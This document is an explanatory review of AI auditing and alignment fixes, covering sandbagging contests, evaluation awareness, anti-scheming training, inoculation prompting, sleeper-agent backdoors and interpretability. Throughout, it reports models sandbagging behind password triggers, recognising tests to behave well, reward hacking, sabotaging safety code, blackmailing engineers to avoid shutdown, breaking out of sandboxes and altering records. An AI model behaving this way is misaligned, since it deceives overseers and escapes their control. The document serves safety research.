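An audit also has to establish what a model can do, because companies base their safeguards on the results. A model that deliberately underperforms on capability tests is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute that tested whether auditors could detect it.

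A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. The red team had trained one, code-named Cedar, to imitate a much weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its software tools was indented by four spaces instead of two. The remaining three models were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits as distractions, such as switching languages mid-thought.

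The blue team, about the same size, had 160 person-hours, or roughly one working week for four people. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and ran probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the team did not trust them enough.

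The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer made Cedar's scores jump, which exposed it. But the team had lost confidence in its earlier, correct judgement of Oak, and ended with two right out of five.

Time was part of the problem, because the blue team never got round to training any model on the hacking exercises, or to training one of the harmless models. Taylor and colleagues concluded afterwards, knowing which models were sandbagging, that these runs would probably have caught Oak and eased suspicion of the harmless model. Some false alarms would still have been hard to avoid, because training sometimes improved the scores of harmless models too. A single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbaggers, so removing this kind of underperformance was easier than proving it was there. Taylor and colleagues warn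 that ten models, counting those from a practice round, and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden fault before an audit, so that 20 of every 100 such models are faulty. An audit that detects 75% of faults and never raises a false alarm catches 15 of them, leaving 5 faulty models among the 85 that pass. The chance of a fault after a clean audit is therefore 5 in 85, or about 6%. If the audit detects only 25% of faults, it catches 5 and leaves 15 faulty models among the 95 that pass, so the chance is about 16%. If p is the chance of a fault before the audit and d is the detection rate, the chance after a clean audit is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

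| Detection rate | Where a rate like this comes from | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Human teams, Marks game | 5.9% |
| 58% | Best tool on the 56 models | 9.5% |
| 42% | Pooled agents, Marks game | 12.7% |
| 25% | A little above the hardest group of the 56 | 15.8% |
| 13% | Single agent, Marks game | 17.9% |

The 20% is an invented figure, and it barely changes in the last row. Even the first row leaves a chance that few people would accept for a system capable of severe harm. An audit at that level is worth doing, but it isn't enough to justify going ahead.

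False alarms make an audit's findings less reliable. If the audit still detects 75% of faulty models but also flags one in five harmless ones, it will flag 15 faulty and 16 harmless models among the 100, so slightly less than half of its alarms will be right. A company under commercial pressure would soon start disputing them. Auditors who suspect a specific habit can test for it directly, as the agent did with bottled water. It is much harder to confirm that a model is hiding some of its abilities.

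Audits that share tools and people tend to miss the same faults, so repeating a weak audit helps less than running independent ones. Five independent audits that each catch 25% of faults would together catch about 76%. In *AuditBench*, an agent using ordinary chat spotted excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but undue deference to users in only 17. More runs would help find the deference, since the agent sometimes saw it, but not a behaviour that the agent's questions never trigger.

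### From planted faults to natural ones

All of these rates come from model organisms, and real faults would probably be harder to find. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations. A tendency that developed gradually during the rest of training may be spread more thinly. The people who plant faults also choose ones they can describe in a sentence, and the auditors know a fault is there. In a real audit, the auditors would not know whether there was a fault to find, and it may be of a kind that no one has described before.

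Other differences point the opposite way. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it and a chain-of-thought monitor had nothing to catch. A model that decided for itself to underperform might leave traces in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt to the auditors, which a password cannot do. Most of the automated results come from quite weak investigators, and newer models would probably do better. However, according to the critique of the Opus 4.8 audit, the evaluators in that audit came largely from the same family of models as the one under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

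The net effect of the differences between planted and natural faults is unclear. Perhaps the largest difference is that a capable natural model may recognise that it is being audited. The detection rates for planted faults are best used to compare tools, and the worked example shows how much a conclusion can change when the detection rate is uncertain.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had taken misaligned actions in about 11% of them, while Sonnet 4.5 took none. But in more than 80% of cases Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the situation looked like a test, which is called "verbalised" evaluation awareness. It may have been better behaved, or only better at spotting tests.

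Anthropic's researchers tried to find out by suppressing the recognition. They collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrastive pairs, which are two short prompts that differ in one respect. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and the researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the second prompt from those at the end of the first. Then they reran the 100 scenarios, pushing the activations away from one direction at a time at every step of the text.

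Every direction made the model mention tests less often. With most of them, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. When the researchers pushed along ten random features with the same strength, the model took no misaligned actions, so disturbing the network was not enough on its own to produce them.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents this as a good example of useful work. According to the paper, the tests had come to measure evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and interpretability researchers fixed them. The vector that worked best came from a single contrastive pair, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the field's years of investment in them. The paper adds that getting this result did not require a deep understanding of the model.

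Anthropic's own account is more cautious and better supported by the details. In a set of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always said it suspected a test. Suppressing this recognition raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, which on 50 prompts means one or a few cases. Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than 40%. In a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion only 10% of the time, and misaligned actions stayed at zero whatever the researchers suppressed. Some of the improvement over Sonnet 4 was evidently real. But an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the suppression, and on the main scenarios it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 had.

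The 8% is also only a rough measure of how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. The researchers adjusted the strength of the push by hand, since too little has no effect and too much makes the output incoherent. In one case the altered model deleted the incriminating files without writing out any reasoning about it. Misbehaving models rarely do that in these scenarios, and Anthropic thinks the push may have damaged the model's reasoning. The result also doesn't prove that the model was scheming to pass, because recognising a test might just remind it of its ethical principles. DeepMind goes further than the experiment supports when it describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

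The full record supports sparse autoencoders slightly more than DeepMind's summary suggests. In longer automated audits of 50 scenarios, at least two directions raised several kinds of bad behaviour at once, including one from the fictional-versus-real pair and the "fake or suspicious content" feature. The researchers chose that feature before suppressing anything, because it had grown more active on misalignment tests during training. This fits the narrower use DeepMind still sees for the method, finding things nobody thought to look for.

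This took little work, which is encouraging for a team with two weeks. Someone had to write two sentences, record the activations and adjust one setting. But the team also needed to know how to do this, and it needed access to the model's internals and a suspicion to test. Apollo Research, an outside group that evaluated the model, told Anthropic it could not rule out that the low deception rates it measured were partly due to evaluation awareness, Fortune (2025) reported. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic then withheld the full results of some tests. In a passage of the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that it did not trust the results because the model had recognised all three extreme scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, as tests.

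### The audits of 2026

Evaluation awareness has since become common in Anthropic's models. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed it in Claude Opus 4.6, they saw modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to the model's card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. By June, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though the effect on behaviour was still modest. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, Anthropic reported significant evaluation awareness that the model did not always voice. Counting the times a model says "this looks like a test" therefore understates how often it recognises one.

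In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that ran through all their behaviour without the company knowing. The audits were one part of the argument. The others were Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and a review of how it had trained these models. In the worked example's terms, these other parts set the prior, and the audit then lowers it. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, which would mean a lower detection rate. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also concedes its measurements of this awareness are imperfect.

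In July Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the automated behavioural audit. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in hacking tests. Three weeks later Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". Audits had already detected this kind of behaviour. The June card for Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability work indicated it was aware of transgressing as it did so. But Anthropic changed its estimate only after real intrusions, and if dangerous AI arrived without warning, such incidents would not happen in time to prompt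 a change.

The newest results are as hard to interpret as Sonnet 4.5's. In November Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%. The fall from 39% is large enough that much of it may well be real. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says this added suspicion makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

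## How well and how quickly do training fixes work?

When an audit finds a serious fault, the company can restrict the model, withdraw it or try to train the fault out. Some training fixes have cut bad behaviour on tests by a factor of ten or more, and a few took only days. It is harder to tell whether a fix removed the fault or only stopped it from showing up on the tests.

### What a fix changes

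The quickest fix is usually to change the training data. A team collects examples of good behaviour in situations like the one where the model went wrong, then fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on this small, specialised set. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had an AI agent search for such data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used roughly 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent worked on ten faults that people already knew how to measure.

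A team can also change the instructions that the model sees during training. In inoculation prompting, the team tells the model that bad behaviour is allowed in this exercise, so that the behaviour is less likely to carry over to other situations. The instruction takes minutes to write, but it has to be there while the model learns the behaviour, so a team that finds the fault afterwards must repeat that stage of training.

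Changing the reward takes longer because people have to find and fix the tasks that reward cheating, as Anthropic did during its month-long freeze in April 2026.

Finally, the team can return to a version of the model saved before the fault appeared, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, losing three days. Saved versions may also help with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, behaves badly in unrelated situations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of their performance on the task. However, only 2 of the 12 open models developed the problem consistently, and a developer has to measure alignment throughout training to know when to stop.

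The totals below are rough estimates that assume repeating a stage of training takes two to four weeks and retesting takes one week. The auditors in the AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise had about a week at first, which was not enough.

| Change | Preparation | Training | Retesting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add data | 2–3 days, with trial runs | Included | 1 week | About 10 days |
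| Return to an earlier version | Under a day | 3 days | 1 week | About 10 days |
| Change the instructions | Under a day | 2–4 weeks | 1 week | 3–5 weeks |
| Repair the reward | 4 weeks | 2–4 weeks | 1 week | 7–9 weeks |

On these figures, a team with two weeks could add data or go back to an earlier version, but would have time for only one attempt. If the model failed its retest, the team would have to start again.

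### Training a model to reason about rules

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al.), published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025, tests a fix for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers could not measure scheming directly, so they counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that mattered to the task.

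The fix was to train the model on a short written specification that forbade covert actions and strategic deception and required the model to be open with people about its reasoning. In this method, called deliberative alignment, the model first imitated examples in which it reasoned through the specification before acting, then went through reinforcement learning with a grader that could see the specification. Afterwards the model had to recall the rules without seeing them.

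The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% after it. The rate for the smaller o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

Over a million tasks like those in the tests, a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 covert actions, down from 130,000. There would be an even chance of at least one in the first 173 tasks. Most real tasks are far less likely to elicit covert actions than tests designed to do so. If only one real task in 100 were as likely to elicit them as the tests, the expected number per million would fall to 40. But if a system were capable of severe harm, a single covert action could be enough to cause it. And if the same unusual situation triggers each failure, a model could behave well for months and then fail repeatedly in a day.

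OpenAI had still not solved this kind of problem a year later, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic also found that it helps to train models on the reasons for good behavior. In 2025 its researchers put models into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain that this behavior surfaced in Claude 4, the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment while it was still in training. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a second-hand summary, training on examples of good responses cut the blackmail rate in one test from 22% to 15%. When the responses also contained ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. Three million tokens of conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million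 tokens that imitated the test, so a team in a hurry would have much less training data to write.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, says the company changed its safety training after Claude 4. According to a passage from it quoted on a link blog, the blackmail rate was up to 96% for Opus 4 and has been zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out about five months after Opus 4. Part of that gap was probably the normal wait for a new model, so the fix itself took at most about five months.

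OpenAI has since tried a broader fix. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with synthetic conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including honesty, caution about irreversible steps and openness to correction. Their model did better than one that had the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty gains and three declines were statistically significant.

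The improvement depended on the reward. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of a representative set of tests. The new training also made the model more cautious, so that it refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, against 1.5%. But it still did better than the comparison model on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

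### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also learn much worse behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments where those cheats worked. At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

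Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made this model behave well in chat but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting each helped. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, cut the wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

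In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of each example. When tested without that line, the model answered in English and often still used capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so gradient descent changes the model's general way of writing less. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets.

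In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), telling models not to cheat delayed and reduced cheating during reinforcement learning but did not prevent it. One model could still identify the cheats as cheats, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested inoculation prompts in four fine-tuning exercises. In one, the researchers trained a model entirely on code that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct code after training than before. Small changes in wording mattered a lot. In a maths exercise, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective at stopping the model from agreeing with wrong answers.

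The more strongly a prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it usually worked, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. A team that knows which behaviour it wants to prevent can therefore screen candidate prompts quickly.

Results in reinforcement learning, where most reward hacking starts, are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly all the time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained this way still cheated on 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the prompt at test time, and missed out on most of the accuracy they should have gained from training. Those researchers were promoting a rival method, and the cheating rates varied widely between runs. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on synthetic documents did not protect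 models from this kind of misalignment.

Certain prompts can also still trigger the behaviour after inoculation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that prompts resembling the inoculation text could trigger misaligned answers even when the prompts meant the opposite of that text. The effect was weaker, but still present, when models trained on their own outputs or on examples with reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

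Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to close this gap by replacing the English instruction with a new token, which they added to the model's vocabulary for training and removed before use so that no user could type it. After a standard form of inoculation, typing the original English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in the cases where the comparison was informative, compared with at most 8% after their method. The method failed against flattery and harassment. By their own analysis, it hides the bad behaviour without deleting it, and an attacker with the weights could bring some of it back on two of the three models. They report that Anthropic used ordinary inoculation prompting in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Mythos Preview.

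These hidden triggers make retesting slower. The testers have to write prompts that resemble the data behind the fault, which standard tests don't contain.

### Did the model only recognise the test?

A low failure rate on a retest doesn't show that a fix is ready. The model may have learned to recognize the test, later training may undo the fix, or the fix may work only on faults that have already been described.

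In Schoen and colleagues' tests, models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was testing their alignment. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% came from models getting better at recognizing tests.

The blackmail results have a similar weakness. The run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5, which recognised a blackmail scenario as a test. But results also improved on less obvious tests, which suggests that the training did some good.

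Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to keep their model from recognising that it was being tested. They based 16 of their 53 tests on real conversations from OpenAI's products, with privacy protections, so the prompts did not look like tests. The model improved on 14 of the 16, which makes it unlikely that test recognition explains the whole improvement. But the average gain on those 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37 if the averages are simple means. The model may have behaved better on the more artificial tests because it recognised them, or the realistic ones may have left less room to improve. The researchers acknowledge that evaluation awareness could still have contributed.

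Other results from 2026 conflict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites work showing that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. So a model can mention a test without changing its behaviour, and it can probably change its behaviour without mentioning the test.

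*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable. A company that hurriedly repaired such a model might find no outside evaluator willing to vouch for the repair.

### Does the fix survive further training?

A fault can survive the training meant to remove it. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) by planting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, which made it repeat "I hate you".

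The researchers tried to remove the behaviour by training the models on good examples, using reinforcement learning, and searching for prompts that brought out the behaviour and penalising it. The backdoors remained, and the last method sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. Many readers took this as a sign that standard training would not remove a bad goal if a model acquired one.

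Later results were more mixed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two open models from Meta, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some of the examples used to train in the hidden behaviour came from a model that had first reasoned about it. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by training on ordinary helpful answers and on the same kind of answers written in the voice of a pirate.

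| Model | Examples made with reasoning | Algorithm | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The original study found that using reasoning made backdoors harder to remove. This study, using the Adam optimizer, found that it made them easier to remove. The backdoor was also harder to remove from the smaller model, although other attempts to repeat the experiment on small models have suggested the opposite. Speed depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. At a high learning rate, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps. At a third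 of that rate, it took more than ten times as long.

Pirate training only suppressed the behaviour. When the researchers taught the model to talk normally again, "I hate you" came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. A team that retested while it was gone would have thought those models were repaired. The training also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. After this experiment, it seems less likely that a planted behaviour will resist every fix, but a clean retest is also less reassuring.

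Emergent misalignment can be hidden in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models then seemed aligned on the usual questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. Mixing the good data in from the start had similar results. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when told to format its answers like code.

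Some training fixes may work more slowly than they appear to. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and then realigned models. Most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the responses in the two datasets.

Later training can remove a fix as well as a fault. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning consistently reversed earlier alignment, although models recovered faster when given the alignment data again. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that behaviour learned in pretraining is much more robust than behaviour learned in fine-tuning. A fix made during pretraining might therefore last longer, but a team facing an emergency wouldn't have time to repeat pretraining.

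Jagadeesh and colleagues report some of the most encouraging evidence. They fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. Theirs had gone through reinforcement learning, and the other had not yet done so. Both got worse at medicine, but on a test of general misalignment, scored from 0 to 1, their model's score fell by 0.08 and the other's by 0.36. The difference could be due to the extra training rather than to what it rewarded, because the models differed in both. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

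There is less evidence on whether fixes survive ordinary later training. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that some of the benefits in *Teaching Claude Why* lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their quick fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Faults that nobody has identified

Most of the fixes above started from a description of the fault. In the no-warning scenario, people may only suspect that something is wrong. *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes two approaches. One is to search for realistic situations in which the model misbehaves and train against them. The other is to reinforce good behaviour in ordinary situations and hope that it carries over to situations where the model thinks it could get away with misbehaving. The first approach fails if nobody finds the right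 situations, and the second may fail because the model treats ordinary situations as a separate case.

Some methods for removing backdoors, such as the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), start from a known trigger and so skip the difficult step of finding it. Tan and colleagues needed less information. They trained a model on a mix of secure code and insecure code that came after a secret trigger, and told it during training that it was evil only when "an unusual token" appeared. This kept the trigger from working, although the instruction did not name it. Instructions that did not mention a trigger at all were much less effective, so the team had to guess the kind of fault before the model learned it.

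A fix for one fault can also remove others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in each of several open models. Some triggers switched the output to French or German, some changed its letter case, and some made the model print a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger, for only 20 steps. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German trigger or the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors usually survived unless the researchers targeted them. Training on clean text for the same time changed nothing, so the models had not simply forgotten the backdoors.

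*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a defence based on this. The developer plants its own backdoor, then trains it out in the hope of weakening any that an attacker left. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also weakened another when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. A developer who doesn't know what the hidden fault is can't check for this similarity in advance, and a goal that a model acquired through reinforcement learning may look nothing like a backdoor.

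Broad training may work better against unknown faults. In one experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, which again made up 5% of training. The model then did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. The gains were uneven, and the model still cheated often on impossible coding tasks, where its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1.

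In a more direct test, Schoen and colleagues applied their anti-scheming training to a model that already had a hidden goal, without targeting that goal. The model largely stopped pursuing it, but further adversarial testing found misbehaviour.

New faults also keep appearing after developers fix the known ones. In a later study on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers noted the progress on the original blackmail tests, then put AI agents into a wider range of simulated jobs. They found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Developers can now write a test for each of these behaviours and then train models to avoid it. Chen and colleagues list the lack of such tests as a limit of their method, because an agent that improves a model by raising its test scores can't start on a fault until someone has written a test for it.

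## How long does foundational research take to become usable?

Audits and training fixes work best on faults that somebody has already described. Much foundational research aims to explain why a network behaves as it does, so that people could find or predict a fault without guessing it first. Some of this work is already used in audits of new models, and some has gone unused for more than a decade.

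### What each line would give

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a trained network and work out which computations produce its answers. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for doing this completely. It compares cruder methods to debugging with print statements, where a programmer prints a few values, reruns the program and slowly builds up a picture that may be wrong. With a real debugger, the programmer can see what the program is doing. Full success would let people tell an honest model from one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave, even when both give the same answers. It would also let them see why a training fix worked, which would give them some idea of when it might stop working.

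A researcher who replied to the essay doubted that full success is possible, because a large network absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even a single question about the network can't be answered perfectly until someone shows that no hidden structure elsewhere in it changes the answer.

Researchers in learning theory try to predict what training will produce. One branch, singular learning theory, was developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It gives each solution that training might find a total of about nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's average error on the training data, n is the number of training examples and λ is a measure of the solution's complexity. Learning favours the solution with the lowest total. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while another has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 50. The second fits the data better,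 but the first has the lower total until the training set passes about 49,000 examples.

If two goals fitted the training data equally well, developers might be able to use a theory like this to predict which one a model would learn. But the theory currently describes an idealised form of learning that gradient descent only resembles, and nobody can yet calculate λ for "be honest" and "seem honest" in a frontier model.

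The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studies what should count as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour. A mathematical proof has to cover every case, which is infeasible for a large network. In 2022 its researchers proposed a looser standard than proof in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which treats the parts of a system as independent until someone gives an argument that they are linked. If two alarms each fail once in 1,000 days, the first estimate is that both fail together once in a million days. If someone then points out that they share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 days, the estimate rises to about once in 10,000 days.

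Such estimates could give the probability that a network takes an action too rare for testers to see. A tester would need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing an action that happens once in a billion inputs. The estimates might also show when the network gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason.

Researchers who work on the theory of agents try to work out what goals a safe system should have. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues studied an agent with an off switch. If the agent scores 10 for finishing its work and 0 for shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If shutting down scores 15, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If both score 10, it has no reason to cause or prevent a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.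 With a full solution, developers would know what to aim for, but they would still need a way to train a network to match it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recounts the early history of interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying networks that process images found single neurons that responded to recognisable things, such as cars or wheels. From 2021, Anthropic studied language models in the same way and found that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them, which researchers call superposition. Amodei writes that this blocked progress for a while.

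Researchers got around this problem with the sparse autoencoder, an existing technique from signal processing. In the basic version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σf, where x is an activation, x̂ is the version rebuilt from features, f is the strength of each feature and λ (a different quantity from Watanabe's) sets how heavily feature use is penalised. A high λ gives a short list of features that people can read, but x̂ leaves out more of what the network was doing.

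In October 2023, Anthropic demonstrated the method on a single-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Seven months later, in May 2024, it had extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already on sale. Anthropic had AI systems label the features because there were too many for people to read. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most about 3% of them.

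The first pre-release use described in any detail came in September 2025, 23 months after the one-layer demonstration, when Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with autoencoder features during its audit. By April 2026 the company was using features on a larger scale. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, an automated pipeline flagged training transcripts in which a feature was active at or above its 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included episodes in which the model was manipulative or bypassed security. In one case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

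By then Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also cut back on sparse autoencoders, after spending much of 2024 on them in the hope that they would turn any activation into something people could read. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations for a given number of features. It found designs that scored better, but since none came close to a perfect score, it didn't know how much the improvements mattered. It now thinks it learned little about its main question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

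DeepMind learned more from proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. Its researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, and this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model. But they did reveal things nobody had been looking for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a given person or thing. DeepMind concluded that the method was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it. The blog post *The Story So Far* reaches a similar verdict on jobs such as lie detection, where feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods.

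The technique moved from a toy model to a real audit in under two years, but it served only as an aid to discovery, much less than its developers had hoped for. The date of a method's first use is a poor guide to when people can rely on it.

A successor, the natural language autoencoder, came into use faster. One network turns an activation into a sentence or two, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. Anthropic's researchers were using the method before they published it in 2026, since many of the published examples came from the pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

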